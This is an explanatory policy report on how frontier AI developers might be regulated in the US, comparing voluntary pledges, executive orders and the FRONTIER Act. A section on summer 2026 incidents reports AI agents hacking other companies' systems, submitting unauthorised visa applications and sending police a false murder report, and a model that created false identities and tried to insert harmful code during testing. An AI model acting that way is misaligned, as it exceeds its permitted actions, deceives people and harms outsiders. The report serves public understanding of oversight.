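# Should frontier AI developers be regulated by statute? The developers' own proposals and how they have been received

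## What a law for frontier models would do, and how the question reached Congress

Frontier models are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier developers are the companies that train them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, though other American firms such as Meta and Microsoft and Chinese firms such as DeepSeek also train frontier models. During 2026 the leading developers asked the US Congress for binding law on their most capable models. President Donald Trump's White House prefers that they regulate themselves. Congress has not yet passed a general AI safety statute, meaning one that imposes safety duties on these developers and gives an agency the means to enforce them.

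The requests became more urgent towards the end of the year. On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline of frontier AI legislation. The same day, OpenAI's co-founders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence (VandeHei and Allen, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, 2026). Companies rarely ask for limits on their own products, but there is some reason for caution, because positions in this industry have changed before. Altman asked lawmakers for regulation in 2023, but two years later he and three other technology executives pressed the Senate for as little as possible, according to Axios (2025).

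The White House has answered with an accord on safety controls, which six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding", Basu reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and intend to legislate when they take control in January 2027. But Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that in early December there was still no clear consensus on which core ideas could become law.

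### What a statute adds to a pledge or an order

A voluntary commitment is a promise that a company can decline to make, or later abandon, without legal penalty. An executive order is a written directive from the president. It can have the force of law only if it draws on a power that the Constitution grants the president or that Congress has delegated (Richards, 2021, *Executive Orders*). A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it can create new duties.

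The clearest difference between the accord and a statute is that a statute would cover any company that met its definitions, willing or not. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the September meeting at the White House but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Amodei relies heavily on this difference in arguing for legislation: "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

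An executive order can fill that gap only if an existing statute supplies the power, which is sometimes the case. Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models created only a voluntary scheme, under which developers could give the government access before release. But *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that in the same month the government issued an export control directive barring non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Without an AI statute, the government can still act, but it does so using powers that Congress wrote for other purposes, and developers have no published safety standard to try to meet. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), describes that June's restrictions as a de facto licensing scheme.

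A law could also impose penalties and require developers to share information. A company that breaks a pledge mostly risks its reputation, and it usually decides what outsiders see. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, a developer that broke the reporting rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day, and the largest developers would have to open unredacted records to outside reviewers at any time, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

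Statutes also last longer than executive orders, which later presidents are generally free to repeal. The Congressional Research Service's *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) gives the example of a 1992 order by President George H. W. Bush that required federal contractors to tell their workers that they need not join a union. Bill Clinton reversed the order in 1993, George W. Bush reversed Clinton in 2001, and Barack Obama reversed Bush in 2009. Trump likewise revoked President Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI safety when he returned to office. A president cannot repeal a statute alone but can appoint officials who enforce it weakly, so a statute's durability matters less under an administration that dislikes it.

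Courts can review both orders and statutes. The Supreme Court has held that the president's own actions are not directly reviewable under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law that governs how agencies make decisions. Richards explains that challenges to an order therefore tend to depend on whether the president had the authority to issue it. In a statute, Congress can go further and specify what an official must find before acting, who carries the burden of proof and which court hears the appeal. These rules matter most if the government has the power to stop a model. The Center for American Progress argues that any power to restrict a model needs mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

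The main risk of a statute is that Congress may write it too early or get it wrong, and then be slow to fix it. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says this worry shaped Anthropic's position in 2023 and 2024. The company expected serious risks but did not know what form they would take or how best to test for them, so it supported transparency laws and left heavier duties for later. He now thinks the risks are definite enough for those duties, mainly because Mythos proved so good at finding weaknesses in software. A reader could accept this about cyberattacks but still doubt it about a model escaping its developer's control, where he writes only that serious risks "may not be far behind".

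### The tools, from disclosure to licensing

"Regulation" can mean anything from light duties to heavy ones, and people on all sides explain it by comparison with older industries. Amodei likens frontier models to cars, aircraft and medicines, and treats the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as the example to follow. Kevin Hassett, the White House economic adviser, compared a plan for government clearance of new models to the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of medicines, according to National Law Review's *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*. David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, compares regulation to the queue at the Department of Motor Vehicles.

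Disclosure, the lightest tool, would require a frontier developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it tests for severe risks and decides whether to release a model, much as a drug company prints a medicine's known side effects on its label. Incident reporting would add a duty to alert the authorities, like the one aircraft manufacturers have to report certain defects to the FAA. It would cover events such as a loss of control over a model or the theft of its weights, the trained parameters that a thief could use to run it. Under either duty, the AI developer would still make every decision.

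In an audit, an outsider checks a company's conduct. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that works under a government regulator, sends examiners to check whether American stockbrokers follow the rules. An auditor of an AI company would check whether it had done what its safety framework promised, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Mandatory testing examines the product instead. A medicine has to go through clinical trials however good its maker's procedures are, and Amodei's June proposal would require a qualified third party to test every model above a certain size in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers.

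Blocking power is the legal authority to prevent, suspend or reverse the development, release or use of a model. Its purpose is to let someone act on test results, which may otherwise change nothing. The FAA used its version in March 2019, when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. Licensing before training would be a heavier requirement. An AI developer would need permission before it started a training run, and officials would have to judge a plan, since there would be no finished model to test. The closest parallel is the rule that a drug company must submit its plans to the FDA, which can halt them, before it gives a new compound to the first human volunteer. OpenAI openly advocated licensing powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS.

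Sacks objected to the comparisons with the FAA and FDA in August 2026, saying that the agencies take years to approve new products and that China would win in the meantime. His remarks appear in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). He also called the "self-regulatory" label on a FINRA for AI a fig leaf, because the new body would answer to the government and approve models before release. Amodei gives some support to the point about delay in his own essay, where he writes that drugs usually take seven to eight years to get through their regulators and asks for faster approval of medicines. Developers replace their leading models within months, so a review at that pace would amount to a ban. But a law could set a deadline of weeks instead. The comparisons tell us little about the burden on developers without details of the deadline, the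 standard a model must meet, and what happens if the examiners run late.

### Which models, which harms and whose law

Most frontier AI laws and bills set their scope with a compute threshold, based on the total number of arithmetical operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The usual American threshold is 10^26, or a hundred trillion trillion operations, while the European Union's AI Act applies its heaviest duties from 10^25. According to CSIS, the research group Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 as of May 2026 and around fifteen more between the two thresholds. These are outside estimates, and the numbers have probably risen since.

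Lawmakers like compute because a developer can count it before anyone knows what the model can do, but it is a rough proxy for danger. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a frontier bill in 2024 partly on the ground that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones. European officials can respond to that problem by designating a model below the threshold. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the responsible official raise its thresholds but not lower them, which looks like a weakness if training methods become more efficient. The bill also counts operations spent on later fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer could not stay under the threshold by shifting work to a later stage.

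Revenue and spending thresholds spare small firms. California's law reserves its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A revenue test alone misses a laboratory that has raised and spent billions but sold little, and the FRONTIER Act tries to cover such laboratories by adding a spending test. It classes developers as "large" if they have had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months, and as "very large" if the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion. But a company must meet both tests, so a laboratory with enormous spending and almost no sales would still face only the lightest duties.

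The harms that these laws address are narrower than the public argument about AI might suggest. In the FRONTIER Act a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also take one of three forms:

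- The model gives help that is not publicly available in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

State laws use similar figures, though earlier drafts of some set the threshold at 100 deaths. The definition does not cover job losses. It probably would not cover an AI fraud that took $2,000 from each of a million people in separate thefts either, because no single incident would come near $1 billion. The European rules also cover large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

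The last concept is preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier AI laws, and Congress would have to decide whether to override them. It could set a ceiling, which forbids states to demand more than the federal law does, or a floor, which lets them demand more. FedScoop's *White House gives Congress its AI policy wishlist in new legislative framework* reported in March 2026 that the White House wants uniformity, arguing that a patchwork of conflicting state laws would hold back American innovation. But only Congress has the authority for broad preemption, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) points out. When Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling agencies to challenge state AI laws, Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states". Because the White House needs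 Congress, supporters of safety duties have something to bargain with, which helps to explain why the FRONTIER Act contains both safety duties and preemption.

### Timeline, 2023 to December 2026

In May 2023, Altman asked for regulation at a Senate hearing. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* followed in July, and Biden's executive order on AI in October. The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments came in May 2024 and the EU AI Act in June, and Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September. In January 2025, Trump revoked Biden's order, and in July the Senate voted 99–1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws. California's SB 53 followed in September, and New York's RAISE Act and Trump's order against state AI laws in December. The White House's legislative framework came in March 2026, and the restricted release of Mythos in April. The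 Great American AI Act discussion draft, Anthropic's legislative proposal, Trump's order on frontier models and the export control directive all came in June. Illinois's SB 315 and the introduction of the FRONTIER Act followed in July. Amodei first called for frontier development to slow on 12 September, and the White House accord followed on 29 September. The midterm elections were held on 3 November. On 30 November, Amodei outlined legislation and OpenAI called for shared limits. The Senate Banking Committee held a hearing with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, on 3 December.

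## Voluntary arrangements with the White House: their terms, the case for them and their record

The White House's alternative to a statute rests mainly on two documents, both voluntary. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to show the government their most capable models before release. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which he and six technology executives signed on 29 September, is a one-page pledge about how the companies will check their own work.

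### The executive order of June 2026

The government was already testing models by agreement when Trump signed the order. In May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, expanded its agreements with developers. The agreements let officials evaluate models before and after their public release and do related research, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Chris Fall had just become CAISI's director, after Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, reportedly lost the job within four days.

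The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to develop classified benchmarks of a model's advanced cyber capabilities. They also had to set the level of capability at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA.

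Unlike a compute threshold, a test of ability would catch a small model that was very good at hacking. But a developer depends on the government to learn how its model performs on a classified benchmark, and officials share their assessments only "as appropriate". The order also covers only cyber skill, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking.

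A developer that wants to take part asks the government whether a model still under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days, with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order's examples include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

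This arrangement is closer to a head start for defenders than to the 30-day pre-release review that some coverage described. Defenders can use the model to find and fix weaknesses before attackers have anything as good. The order contains no procedure for delaying a release if officials find something alarming.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This disclaimer applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws. The export controls that the government placed on two Anthropic models in the same month were therefore compatible with the order's wording, though they made the scheme look less voluntary.

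Trump had planned to sign an earlier draft on 21 May. He called off the signing because he disliked "certain aspects" of the draft, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*). Mitchell describes the May draft as broader than the order Trump later signed, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical.

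The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable differences between the texts: the draft had allowed the government up to 90 days of access, which some in the industry wanted to cut to 14, and the final version added the Secretary of Commerce to the officials consulted. On that reading, Lennett is closer to being right, and the delay gained the industry 60 days, which is still a long time in this industry.

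The law firm Ropes & Gray thinks the order matters more than its form suggests because it builds "significant institutional architecture", including the NSA's benchmarks and the review window (*Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order*, 2026). This seems right, since the tests and the staff would already exist if a later Congress wanted to make the review compulsory.

The administration kept the resulting framework confidential, so outsiders cannot easily tell what participating developers have agreed to do or whether they have done it. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a coalition of advocates asked Trump on 9 September to publish the framework. The coalition praised the administration's efforts on AI but argued that a federal process for reviewing frontier systems "must be public".

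### The accord of September 2026

"Super intelligence" in the accord's title is Trump's replacement for the term "artificial intelligence". On the day of the signing, he ordered federal agencies to use the new term where the law allows and to propose a federal definition within 60 days. The accord therefore concerns the models that companies are building now, as well as any future system that greatly exceeds human ability.

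It sets out four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes in some detail:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and deployment, especially for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that the controls and monitoring work, and gets problems fixed.
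3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of whether they work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the controls, receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and sees that the company deals with whatever they find.

The six executives who signed were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Those who attended without signing included Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir, according to Hindustan Times. Microsoft's is probably the most important missing signature, because the company trains its own frontier models.

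The third layer is the most substantial part of the accord, since developers now do much of their own safety testing. But Business Standard points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method. Each company can choose its own auditor and agree with it on what to examine, which a stockbroker cannot do with FINRA. The auditor's findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers involves a report to the government or the public.

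The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices, which could eventually become part of laws or regulations. This clause doesn't commit anyone to supporting a bill, but it does give legislators a list of controls that six leading companies have accepted in principle. That would make it awkward for any of them to argue later that outside audits are unworkable. Zuckerberg called the accord "a start" and said it was not meant to be the only thing the companies would do, according to The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026). At least two signatories, Amodei and Brockman, were publicly asking for more by the end of November.

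### The administration's case against a statute

Trump's main argument is about speed. When he called off the May signing, he said he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" (binarybreakaway, 2026, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*). His administration presents AI as an economic and strategic competition, particularly with China, according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*. If Chinese developers are only months behind, a review that takes months could use up the whole lead, and the United States would then have less influence over how anyone builds AI.

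Rapid deployment can also be defended on safety grounds. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, a fact sheet on the June order, gives the administration's goal as the rapid deployment of "the best and safest tech" against threats. Powerful models are very good at finding weaknesses in software, so a hospital that has to wait for one stays exposed for longer. This argument is persuasive for cyberattacks, because a defender with early access can repair the flaw, but much less so for biological weapons, where an early release may help an attacker and there is no quick remedy for the victims.

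Rules can also date quickly. For example, the voluntary commitments that the Biden White House obtained in July 2023 applied to models more powerful than the industry's frontier at the time, and named GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among the models to exceed. By September, when eight more companies signed, the White House had changed the test to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). An administration can make such a change in a press release, but Congress would have to amend a law unless it had let an agency update the definition, as it often does in other fields.

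Wang and colleagues are critical of voluntary schemes overall but grant that such schemes have some advantages. Companies can try different ways of meeting a commitment and can aim at something other than minimising their legal risk. A developer that faced large fines for breaking its safety framework might publish one that promises very little. Voluntary promises can also outlast the president who obtained them. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody undid the companies' commitments.

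The administration also expects customers and existing law to discipline developers. Zuckerberg said the accord was meant to give "the American people and our customers confidence" that the technology works as intended. A bank will not connect an AI agent to its systems if it thinks the agent might break into somebody else's. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who leads Trump's AI task force, said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible" (MeriTalk, *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, 2026).

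Both forms of discipline have gaps. Customers punish a supplier whose product harms them, but harm to a stranger affects sales only if it becomes public. The June order directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. But the main federal computer-crime statute generally requires intentional or knowing conduct, which would be hard to prove against a company whose agent did something nobody had asked for. Civil lawsuits can sometimes compensate victims without proof of intent, but they come after the harm, and a catastrophe could easily cost more than a developer can pay.

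Compliance therefore depends on the companies' own sense of obligation. Trump told reporters that he was seeing "tremendous self-policing" and that the companies understood they had to do it. He has also ruled out federal AI regulation, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*. A "morally binding" promise can still influence a company that cares about its reputation, if others can find out when it breaks the promise.

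### How companies kept their 2023 commitments

Sixteen companies signed the 2023 White House commitments: seven in July 2023, eight in September and Apple in July 2024. They made eight promises, including to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights from theft, help people identify AI-generated content and publish reports on what models can do. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

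Wang and colleagues divided the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' wording. The promise to protect model weights, for example, became three indicators: cybersecurity practices for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff have access. The researchers then searched each company's public documents up to the end of 2024, using a language model to help find them. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its documents showed that it had done what it promised, and 0 otherwise.

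The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The average for the promise to protect model weights was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero, including Meta and Nvidia, which have now signed the accord. This promise is important for limiting catastrophic risk because a stolen model can run without the developer's safeguards.

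These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Apart from the promise to publish reports, the commitments did not require companies to disclose anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep quiet about how it guards its weights. Some of the sixteen hardly develop models at all, so a zero for weight security means little in their case. The scores could also be too high, because the researchers relied on companies' own documents and did not inspect their practices. It is therefore safer to conclude that, more than a year after most of the companies signed, an outsider reading everything they had published could confirm only about half of their promises than to conclude that they broke 47% of them.

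The leading developers did better than the rest. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, the six members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, each scored at least 60%. This gives self-policing some support, since these companies train many of the most capable models. But the study could not establish how much the commitments had changed their behaviour, because a safety-minded company might have done the same things anyway.

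Wang and colleagues blame much of the problem on the design of the commitments, which had no mechanism for monitoring whether companies kept them. They recommend that future promises be precise, suit the kind of company making them, and allow the public to verify the results. The accord improves on the commitments in one respect, because an outside auditor will examine each company's controls. But the auditor reports to the board, so public verification is no better. Anyone who repeats the study in two years may again have to rely on what the companies choose to publish.

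The accord also covers fewer companies than the 2023 commitments. All but one of its six signatories, xAI, had made those commitments. Microsoft and Amazon, both among the better performers in the study, have not signed the accord.

### The incidents of summer 2026

During the summer, AI agents acted outside the limits their developers had intended. Hindustan Times, citing Reuters, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents in which their agents hacked into other companies' systems. Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August, according to MeriTalk, citing The New York Times. Another Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false report of a murder, according to TRT Haber's *Anthropic'in yapay zekası sahte cinayet ihbarında bulundu*, a report by Turkey's public broadcaster.

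These incidents fall far short of catastrophic risk as American bills define it. They still matter for the choice between a pledge and a law, because they involved some of the developers that take safety most seriously, and outsiders who had no part in the tests had to deal with the results.

The companies revealed several of these incidents themselves, though no federal AI safety statute required them to. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. So the companies seem to have disclosed the hacking and the false murder report largely by choice, which counts in favour of voluntary arrangements. The public learned of the visa applications, however, from press reports and a State Department spokesman.

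The timing is harder to defend, because Anthropic took more than two months to tell the police that the murder report was false, according to TRT Haber. A legal duty to report would normally come with a deadline that applied whether or not disclosure suited the company. It might not have helped with detection, however, since the visa applications came from tests spread over several months and a developer cannot report an incident it has not noticed. The accord's first two layers, which cover monitoring and checking that the monitoring works, address detection more directly than a reporting rule would.

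Outside testers also found deceptive behaviour by a model, so the public did not have to rely on the developer for the finding. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had created false identities, contacted real people and tried to add harmful code to a widely used software project during a test. The institute called it the most serious case of AI deception documented so far, according to TRT Haber.

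On 10 October the task force told AI companies to report and immediately remedy any rogue behaviour by their products. Gold (2026) calls this a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over developers in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force's leaders warned they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action".

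TRT Haber's conclusion that the instruction ended the era of voluntary reporting seems premature. A week later, in an interview on 17 October, Clayton cited the visa applications in explaining why the task force was still considering mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk. He also said Americans wanted to know that the government was "the cop on the beat". That role is hard to reconcile with Trump's refusal to regulate, because the government would need rules to enforce.

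The government has some legal means of holding companies to their word. Andrew Ferguson, one of the task force's leaders, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers. If a developer advertised an outside audit and never had one, the commission might have a case. But it would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead consumers, and a company could avoid such a case by saying little in public about its audits.

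### What has happened under the accord since September

Trump announced the task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Besides Clayton and Ferguson, its leaders are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director Jay Clayton* (2026). At first the task force had no stated role in enforcing the accord, as El Cronista noted.

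It acquired a more definite one on 15 October, when it adopted its charter. Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, took charge of a working group on the accord, while Michael began work on a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems, according to Stan. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control of models. It discussed no new laws or rules at that meeting.

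The six companies met the task force on 3 December and agreed the first deadlines for carrying out the accord. By 31 December each is to form its internal monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have its independent board committee meet to review compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

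These dates make the accord easier to check. A company either will or won't have hired an auditor by the new year, while much of the 2023 text allowed no such yes-or-no test. But the companies took nine weeks to agree on a date for hiring auditors, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). An auditor hired at the end of December could hardly complete a serious examination of a frontier developer by the end of January, so the first board reviews will probably depend on what the company's own staff tell the directors.

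The task force has 120 days from the adoption of its charter to make recommendations, so they are due in mid-February, about six weeks after the new Congress convenes. Clayton has said that it will look at existing law and consider what Congress could do. According to El Cronista, he mentioned finance as a model, where the Federal Reserve and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which both have statutory powers, worked out their approach to risk with the industry.

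## The FRONTIER Act and where Congress stands

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the main frontier AI bill in Congress, and people usually judge the developers' own proposals against it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a graduate degree in AI, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in the House on 23 July 2026, with two more cosponsors from each party. The Los Angeles Times article *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest and most comprehensive federal regulation of the industry yet proposed.

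### Three tiers of duties

The Act would apply to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. It sorts developers into tiers based on their own and their affiliates' revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier must also meet the requirements of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over 36 months | Main duties |
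|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report on risks from internal use; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) |

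The bill text from the U.S. House of Representatives requires a developer to publish its report on a model no later than the model's release. The report gives the results of any catastrophic risk assessments and the extent to which outsiders took part. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but must send the government a full copy. A developer that first shares a model confidentially for security reasons, for example to give infrastructure operators time to fix their software, can send the report to the government and publish it later.

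The FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident after learning enough to reasonably believe one had occurred. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Loss of control of a model counts as an incident even if nobody is hurt, which makes the duty wider than California's. In July, OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had breached Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during an internal evaluation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The Act would probably have required a report on that breach, though the bill does not define loss of control.

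A large developer's safety framework would have to cover the security of model weights and decisions about both internal use and release. About every three months, the developer would also send the government a summary of the catastrophic risks from its internal use of models, giving officials some information about models the public has not yet seen.

### The new office and its deadlines

A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the scheme. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary would have to issue three sets of rules:

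- minimum requirements for safety frameworks;
- conditions for licensing and overseeing IVOs;
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is large enough to require a new disclosure.

The minimum requirements are probably the most important of these, because an audit against an undemanding framework achieves little.

The framework and audit duties would start a year after enactment. Very large developers would have to retain an IVO within a year after the first suitable one received its licence. If the Under Secretary took the full 180 days to write the licensing rules, that deadline would fall at least 18 months after enactment, and later if licensing went slowly.

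The bill creates this office in a single line of its definitions. It lets the Under Secretary charge large developers fees to cover the cost of registration, but it authorises no other funding. A new office seems unlikely to be able to recruit specialists, consult the public and finish three technical rules in six months. A LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, predicts "an unprepared, underpowered office" if the bill passes in anything like its present form.

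### What an IVO would have to judge

Unlike an ordinary auditor, an IVO would judge whether a developer's framework and overall safeguards were good enough. The safeguards would have to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both.

This means an evaluator must not only find out what a model can do, but also estimate the chance that it will contribute to a catastrophe, how bad the catastrophe would be and how much good the model will do, and then compare them. Suppose an IVO thinks there is a 1% chance that a model will contribute to an attack that kills 10,000 people. The expected loss is 100 lives, or $1 billion at $10 million per life, which is roughly the value US agencies use. A popular model might easily bring its users tens of billions of dollars in benefits, so it would pass by this calculation, although many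 people would find a 1% chance of such an attack unacceptable. The bill does not prescribe a formula, so one IVO could give extra weight to disasters while another might not.

The definition also leaves open whose benefits count, so a developer could argue for including its own profits. It leaves unclear whether to subtract benefits that people would have got from a safer model. Because the test compares total benefits with total risk, a very useful model could pass even if its developer left out a cheap safeguard.

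There is still a reasonable case for the test. Any very capable model carries some risk, so a standard that ignored benefits might rule out all such models. The bill also lets IVOs choose their testing methods, subject to the Under Secretary's approval. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the IVO idea, argues that competing verifiers can keep improving their methods, whereas writing the methods into statute would freeze them. An IVO could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy.

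IVOs would report at least every six months, but they would not approve models before release. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that developers, who have a strong incentive to release, would do the cost-benefit analysis themselves. The objection is right about the decision to release, but for very large developers, an IVO would at least review the reasoning periodically and report its view to the government.

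If an IVO found a weakness, the developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would then have seven days to say whether the response was adequate. The developer would also have to publish a redacted version of the original assessment. The government could fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but not for rejecting the IVO's advice or simply because an IVO found its safeguards inadequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then restrict the model by emergency order. The bill's most important omission seems to be tools for closing gaps before a catastrophe is imminent, which Fathom wants the government to have.

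Failure to register would carry a fine of $10,000 a day. Defying an emergency order could carry a fine of $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Most other violations could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million over a year. The US attorney general could sue to collect all of these fines. State attorneys general who had opted in to receive developers' reports could also sue, except over emergency orders.

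### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan released a much broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, on 4 June. The 269-page draft covered research funding, cybersecurity, teacher training and workforce programmes as well as frontier models. It would also have doubled the fines for several kinds of fraud committed with AI, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026). Its frontier provisions already included safety frameworks, incident reports and IVOs.

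Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the sponsors split up the draft because, as a single bill, it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The House Science Committee approved its share in July, but none of those bills had reached the House floor by mid-September. The frontier provisions became the FRONTIER Act and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee.

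In the seven weeks between draft and bill, the sponsors strengthened the auditing and reporting provisions and narrowed the preemption of state law to catastrophic risk, but they also dropped the preemption's three-year limit. The draft would have given CAISI a basis in statute and authorised $100 million a year for it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, but the FRONTIER Act does not mention CAISI.

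The changes won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, now backs the bill because of the narrower preemption, according to the office of Rep. Lori Trahan. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he still wanted some flaws fixed. Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that favours lighter regulation, praised it for leaving the rest of the industry alone.

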